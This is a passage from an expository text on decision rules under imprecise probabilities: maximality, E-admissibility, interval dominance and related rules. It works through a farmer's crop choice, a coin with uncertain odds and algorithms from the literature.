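Maximality therefore keeps the acts that Fishburn's partial ordering leaves undominated. The computer scientist Frans Voorbraak, who surveys several ways of extending expected utility in *Partial Probability* (1999), notes that Fishburn had already studied this one in his 1964 book, for probabilities that a person can only rank. The ordering can also be supported by axioms. Alon and Lehrer recount that Giron and Rios in 1980, and later the economist Truman Bewley, kept the usual axioms of expected utility but did not require a person to be able to rank every pair of acts.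 They showed that such a person prefers one act to another only when it has higher expected utility under every distribution in a set. Gilboa and Schmeidler instead kept the complete ranking and weakened the independence axiom.

E-admissibility is connected to Starr's rule because it keeps every act that has a domain inside the credal set, but it ignores the domain's size. When the order of likelihood is known, C's domain is 0.6 per cent of the region and A's is 66.7 per cent, and both crops are kept. Ignoring size avoids the worst problems of measuring domains. If the seed merchant offers a near copy of C, the farmer keeps both C and the copy, and A and B are unaffected. Splitting the dry season into windy and calm springs changes the areas of the domains, but it cannot make an empty domain non-empty or a non-empty one empty.

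Maximality and E-admissibility disagree in only one case in the table, that of the farmer who knows nothing. S is better than A and B when a wet season is certain, and better than C when a dry season is certain, so no single crop dominates it and it is maximal. But S has no domain, so it is not E-admissible. Jansen and colleagues remark that a person with no knowledge should find every act E-admissible unless another act beats it in every state. S is a counterexample unless the other acts include mixed ones, because a random draw among the crops beats S in every season.

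### Strict and weak comparisons

Small differences in the definitions matter when acts tie. Suppose the farmer lowers the upper bound for a wet season from 0.4 to 0.25. B is then better than C everywhere in the credal set except at one corner, (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), where both are worth 6.25. Maximality as defined above keeps C because B is not strictly better under every distribution. E-admissibility also keeps C, whose domain is that single corner. The weak version of the comparison, which Alon and Lehrer use for events and Bewley for acts, ranks B above C because B is never worse and sometimes better, so a farmer who follows it can drop C.

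Because of ties, E-admissibility can also keep acts that nobody should choose. B statewise dominates the act worth (7, 7, 3), but if an average season is certain, both are worth 7, more than any other act, so both would count as E-admissible. Troffaes prevents this by removing statewise dominated acts before applying any of the rules.

### A coin with uncertain odds

Troffaes's own example is a coin that lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28 and 70 per cent. There are six gambles on it:

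| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff | Rules that keep it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | All three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | All three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | All three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | Interval dominance |

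Gamble 5 guarantees 2.35, which is more than gamble 4 can be worth at best, so even interval dominance rules out gamble 4. Gamble 6 passes that test because it could be worth as much as 2.78, but gamble 1 beats it by 0.02 to 0.19 throughout the range. No single gamble beats gamble 5 throughout the range, since it is better than gambles 1 and 3 when heads is unlikely and better than gamble 2 when heads is likely. But gamble 5 is never the best of the six. Gamble 2 is best when the probability of heads is below 0.4, gamble 3 between 0.4 and two thirds, and gamble 1 above that, and the best gamble is always worth at least 2.4.

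Maximin expected utility selects gamble 5, the only gamble that maximality keeps and E-admissibility rejects. A maximin choice therefore need not be E-admissible.

### How the rules nest

The pattern in the coin example holds in general. Every E-admissible act is maximal, and every maximal act passes interval dominance. Troffaes proves this together with two results about rules that look only at the worst or best case. The arguments are short:

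1. If an act is best under some distribution, no rival has a higher expected utility under that distribution. So no rival dominates it over the whole credal set, and it is maximal.
2. If an act fails interval dominance, some rival's lowest expected utility is above the act's highest. The rival is then ahead under every distribution, so the act is not maximal.
3. Take the act with the highest guarantee, and suppose a rival dominated it. Under the rival's own worst distribution, the rival would still be worth more than the act, and the act's guarantee can be no higher than its value there. The rival would then have the higher guarantee, which is a contradiction. So the maximin act is maximal.
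4. Take the act with the highest possible expected utility, and the distribution under which it reaches that value. No rival can be worth more there, so the act is E-admissible.

An optimist who follows the fourth line therefore always makes an E-admissible choice, while a pessimist who follows the third may not.

### Allowing mixed acts

Maximality and E-admissibility keep the same acts if the person can also choose by a chance device. In the coin example, choosing gamble 2 with probability 1/5 and gamble 3 with probability 4/5 gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which beats gamble 5 either way. With this mixed act available, maximality excludes gamble 5 too.

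Such a mixed act always exists, which can be shown with a game between the farmer and an opponent. Suppose an act S is not best under any distribution in the credal set. The farmer chooses a mixture of the crops, the opponent chooses a distribution from the set, and the farmer's score is the mixture's expected lead over S. Whatever the opponent chooses, some crop has a positive expected lead. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the farmer can do as well with one mixture fixed in advance as by replying to the opponent's best distribution, so that mixture beats S under every distribution in the set. When the farmer knows nothing about the probabilities, the opponent's best distribution is (0.475, 0.1625, 0.3625), where every crop leads S by 2.025. The mixture that guarantees 6.025 leads S by the same amount in every season.

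Conversely, an act that is best under some distribution can't be dominated by a mixture, because a mixed act's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of its parts and so can't exceed the best of them. Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility coincide when mixed acts are allowed, provided the credal set is convex and includes its boundary.

A mixture of two E-admissible acts is not always E-admissible. Jansen and colleagues prove that a mixed act is E-admissible exactly when all the acts in the mixture are best under the same distribution. With the bounds, B and C tie for best along a line through the credal set, so any random choice between them is E-admissible. Gambles 1 and 2 on the coin never tie for best, because gamble 3 is better than both wherever they are equal. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected payoff of 2, less than the 2.35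 that gamble 5 pays for certain.

Drawing lots among the gambles that E-admissibility keeps can be worse than choosing one it rejects. If a person picks one of the three E-admissible gambles with equal chances, the expected payoff is between 2.09 and 2.23. The rejected gamble 5 has a higher expected payoff under every distribution. Each of the three gambles is defensible for someone with suitable probabilities, but a random choice among them may not be defensible for anyone.

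People who can't or won't use chance devices have some reason to prefer maximality. At a rent of 6, E-admissibility still rejects S, although each crop is worth only 0.025 more at the meeting point of the three domains. Some crop is better than S whatever the probabilities, but the farmer doesn't know which, and a wrong guess could be costly. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* leaves out mixed acts because health services often cannot randomise their strategies, though it calls this a modelling choice. If the farmer can't make a random draw, its guarantee of 6.025 is no help, and keeping S, as maximality does, seems more sensible. E-admissibility is right to drop S if a draw is possible.

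### Comparing in pairs or all together

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, including Levi, defend E-admissibility in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003) by examining what pairwise comparisons miss. They compare it with maximality and maximin expected utility, which can both be applied by comparing two acts at a time, whereas E-admissibility requires considering all the available acts together.

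This means E-admissibility cannot be expressed as a ranking. S is not E-admissible for the farmer who knows nothing, but it becomes so if the seed merchant runs out of C, because S is then the best act when a wet season is certain. Removing an act can make others E-admissible, but it cannot rule out any that remain, since an act that was best under some distribution is still best under it when there are fewer alternatives. The rule therefore avoids Chernoff's objection to minimax regret, under which the farmer switched from B to C because A was no longer on sale.

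None of the three rules leads a person to accept bets that add up to a guaranteed loss. Schervish and colleagues count a bet as favourable if the rule selects it, and only it, when the alternative is not to bet. For all three rules, a favourable bet has a positive expected value under every distribution in the credal set. If several bets together lost in every state, their combined expected value would be negative, so at least one would have a negative expected value and would not be favourable.

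Their main result concerns credal sets that leave out part of their boundary, which arise from strict statements such as "more than half as likely". Their example has three states and three acts, whose values in those states are (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (1, 0, 0) and (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2). The person thinks that state 1 has a probability of at most 1/3 and that state 2 is at most twice as likely as state 1. When the probability of state 1 is 0.2 or less, state 2 must be strictly less than twice as likely.

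The three acts tie at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which these statements just exclude. Everywhere in the set, one of the first two acts is better than the third, so the third is not E-admissible. But no single mixture of the first two is better than the third throughout the set, because mixtures that do well on one side of the missing point fall short on the other. Maximality therefore keeps the third act even when mixed acts are allowed, whether or not the set includes the missing point. E-admissibility keeps it only if the point is included.

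Schervish and colleagues conclude that E-admissible choices can reveal differences between sets of beliefs that pairwise choices cannot. Maximin expected utility reveals the least, since it yields the same choices for an open set as for that set with its boundary added. This is a good argument about what a theory of rational choice can express. It gives the farmer little practical reason to prefer one rule, though, because questions that elicit bounds could not establish whether a single point on the edge belongs to the set.

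### Finding the acts by computer

For n acts, Troffaes counts 2n linear programmes for interval dominance, which needs only the highest and lowest expected utility of each act. Maximality compares every act with every other, which takes n² − n programmes. With 256 acts, interval dominance takes 512 programmes and maximality takes 65,280. E-admissibility takes only one programme per act, but each is larger. It checks whether some probabilities that fit the farmer's knowledge make the act at least as good as every other.

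For S, with no knowledge, the programme looks for probabilities that satisfy three conditions:

- 12 × p1 + 2 × p2 ≤ 4, so that S is at least as good as A.
- 8 × p1 + 7 × p2 + 3 × p3 ≤ 4, so that S is at least as good as B.
- 3 × p1 + 6 × p2 + 10 × p3 ≤ 4, so that S is at least as good as C.

Multiplying the conditions by 0.1, 0.425 and 0.475 and adding them gives 6.025 ≤ 4, which is impossible. The multipliers are the weights in the mixed act that beats S, so when the search for probabilities fails, it also produces a mixture that explains why.

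Since every E-admissible act is maximal, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* suggests finding the maximal acts first and testing only those for E-admissibility. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as an even earlier filter, because it is cheap and never removes an act that the other two rules would keep. (Interval dominance is less suitable as the final rule for a series of decisions. Troffaes points out that it rules out dynamic programming, the method of solving the last decision first and working backwards, which saves an enormous amount of computation.)

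Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, tested whether the filter pays off. They also proposed a faster method for finding maximal acts, which works as follows with the farmer's bounds:

1. Choose any distribution in the credal set, such as (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and sort the acts by expected utility. C is worth 6.4, B 5.8, A 5.2 and S 4.
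2. Keep the top act, C, without further tests, because it is best under at least one distribution.
3. Compare each other act only with those above it, since an act that is behind under this distribution can't dominate one that is ahead. C does not dominate B, so B stays. C does not dominate A, but B does, so A goes. C dominates S, so S goes.

This takes four comparisons, whereas checking every act against every other would take twelve. Each comparison is also faster, because the computer can stop once it has determined whether the smallest lead is positive or negative, without finding the exact figure.

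The researchers compared this method with two others. One, by Troffaes and Robert Hable, also makes pairwise comparisons but doesn't sort the acts. The other, which Jansen and two co-authors published in 2017, solves one much larger programme for each act. The tests used random problems with 4 or 64 states and 16, 64 or 256 acts. To control how many acts each rule would keep, the researchers raised or lowered an act's payoff by the same amount in every state. In the farmer's case, raising A's payoffs by 0.25 or more would make it maximal under the bounds, and lowering them by more than 0.7 would make it fail interval dominance.

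The sorting method was the fastest in every test, and both pairwise methods were about ten times as fast as the method that uses large programmes. Filtering by interval dominance made the large programmes smaller and so faster to solve, but it slowed down both pairwise methods. Troffaes's 2007 suggestion to filter was therefore poor advice for the best algorithms, at least with the filter as programmed for these tests.

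The credal set may also come from choices people have made. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) starts from a list of acts a person has definitely rejected and works out what the person should reject in other choices. Suppose the farmer says only that C is out of the question while A and B are available. Then every distribution the farmer takes seriously makes A or B better than C, though not necessarily the same crop each time. This removes C's domain from the credal set, and the remaining set isn't convex. The method therefore splits the problem into one search for distributions that make A better than C and another for those that make B better than C. The number of searches multiplies with each further statement of this kind.

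### A rule between the two

In the committee of experts that Jansen and colleagues imagine, an act is E-admissible if some single expert considers it the best. A maximal act needs only one supporter in each pairwise comparison, and the supporters may be different experts with very different probabilities. Their own rule, Eε-admissibility, also allows different supporters but requires their probabilities to be within a distance ε of each other. The distance between two experts is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each state, which is at most 2. The rule is the same as E-admissibility when ε is 0 and the same as maximality when ε is large enough.

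Their example has two states, and the probability of the first is between 0.3 and 0.8. The four acts are worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.31). Only the first two are E-admissible, but all four are maximal, and the last two tie for the highest guarantee. The fourth act is at least as good as the first when the probability of state 1 is 0.44 or less, and at least as good as the second when it is 0.53 or more. These probabilities are close together, so the fourth act qualifies at an ε of 0.2. The third act does not qualify at 0.3, because the probabilities of state 1 needed to support it against the other acts range from 0.3 to 0.6. Jansen and colleagues suggest this is a reason to prefer the fourth act to the third.

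The rule also separates two cases that E-admissibility treats alike. When the farmer knows nothing and the rent is 4, S qualifies only if ε is at least 1.31, because the closest experts who could support it, one against C and one against B, have probabilities as far apart as (6/7, 0, 1/7) and (0.2, 0, 0.8). At a rent of 6, an ε of less than 0.02 is enough. The smallest ε at which an act qualifies is a good measure of how close the act is to being best. But the farmer's situation doesn't determine what ε should be, so the rule is more useful for describing the options than for choosing one.

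### When too many acts remain

Voorbraak complains that extending expected utility in this way "leaves many choices open" if the probabilities are highly indeterminate. In Voorbraak's example, a robot must recharge its battery in one of two rooms, each behind a door that may be closed. The robot knows that the door of room 1 is open at least 40 per cent of the time and knows nothing about room 2. Neither room dominates the other, since room 2's door might be open more often, though many people would head for room 1. Manski argues more generally that decision theorists agree nobody should choose a dominated act, and that the "fundamentally hard part" is choosing among the acts that remain.

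One answer is to interpret the result as a list of rejections, as Decadt and colleagues do. The model gives good grounds for dropping some acts but does not contain enough information to choose among the rest. On this view, the complaint should be about the farmer's limited knowledge. More knowledge helps, and it never brings back an act that these rules have dropped. Under maximin expected utility, more knowledge can bring back a dropped act, as when the farmer switched from B to C after learning the exact probabilities.

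But the farmer must plant something. Voorbraak suggests three ways to proceed when learning more is too slow or too expensive:

- Add an assumption, and keep it separate from the evidence. With the order of likelihood known, assuming a gap of three percentage points between the seasons is enough to drop C.
- Accept any act that is good enough. Under the bounds, B can fall short of the best act by at most 1.4 in expected utility and C by at most 2, so a farmer who can accept a shortfall of 1.5 can plant B.
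- Apply a sharper rule to the acts that remain.

The difficulty with the third is that there are several sharper rules, and they can disagree. For the robot, minimax regret and maximin both favour room 1. Suppose the robot then learns that room 1 is open between 40 and 80 per cent of the time and room 2 between 50 and 60. Minimax regret still favours room 1, because choosing it lowers the chance of finding the room open by at most 20 percentage points, while choosing room 2 can lower it by 30. Maximin now favours room 2, which is open at least half the time. Voorbraak therefore prefers to use regret as a test of whether an act is acceptable.

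In Levi's own theory, as Schervish and colleagues describe it, a person first finds the E-admissible acts and then chooses among them using other considerations, such as security. If security means the highest guaranteed expected utility, the farmer with the bounds plants B. In the coin example, the person takes gamble 3, which guarantees 2.28. Gamble 5 guarantees more, but the first step has already ruled it out. This order prevents a person from choosing, for the sake of security, an act that nobody in the committee of experts would call best.

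*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) proposes ranking one act above another when both its lowest and its highest expected utility are higher. This rule ranks every pair of acts that Fishburn's test ranks, and some that it doesn't. Under the bounds, it ranks B above C, as Freeling's similar rule does, and the objection to Freeling's rule applies here too.

A different response is to limit how many acts the farmer has to consider. Maximality can return every act on the list, which is a burden if there are hundreds. In *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty*, Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) let the farmer set a maximum number of acts in advance. In one version, the farmer picks an act from a proposed shortlist, and an opponent then offers the act outside the shortlist that could beat the chosen act by the most. The best shortlist keeps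 this possible loss smallest.

If the farmer knows the order of likelihood and wants to keep only one act, the rule selects A, which can fall short of another act by at most 1.67. If the farmer keeps two, the rule selects A and B. The farmer can then choose B, which falls short of C, the only crop left out, by at most 0.33. Dropping C this way seems fair, since it is hardly ever best.

A longer shortlist need not contain every act on a shorter one, though. In an example with five acts, four of them maximal, the best single act is not in the best pair. The shortlist always includes at least one maximal act, but other acts on it may be dominated. Another version, in which the opponent first chooses an act outside the shortlist and the person then chooses one from it, agreed with maximality more often in the researchers' simulations.
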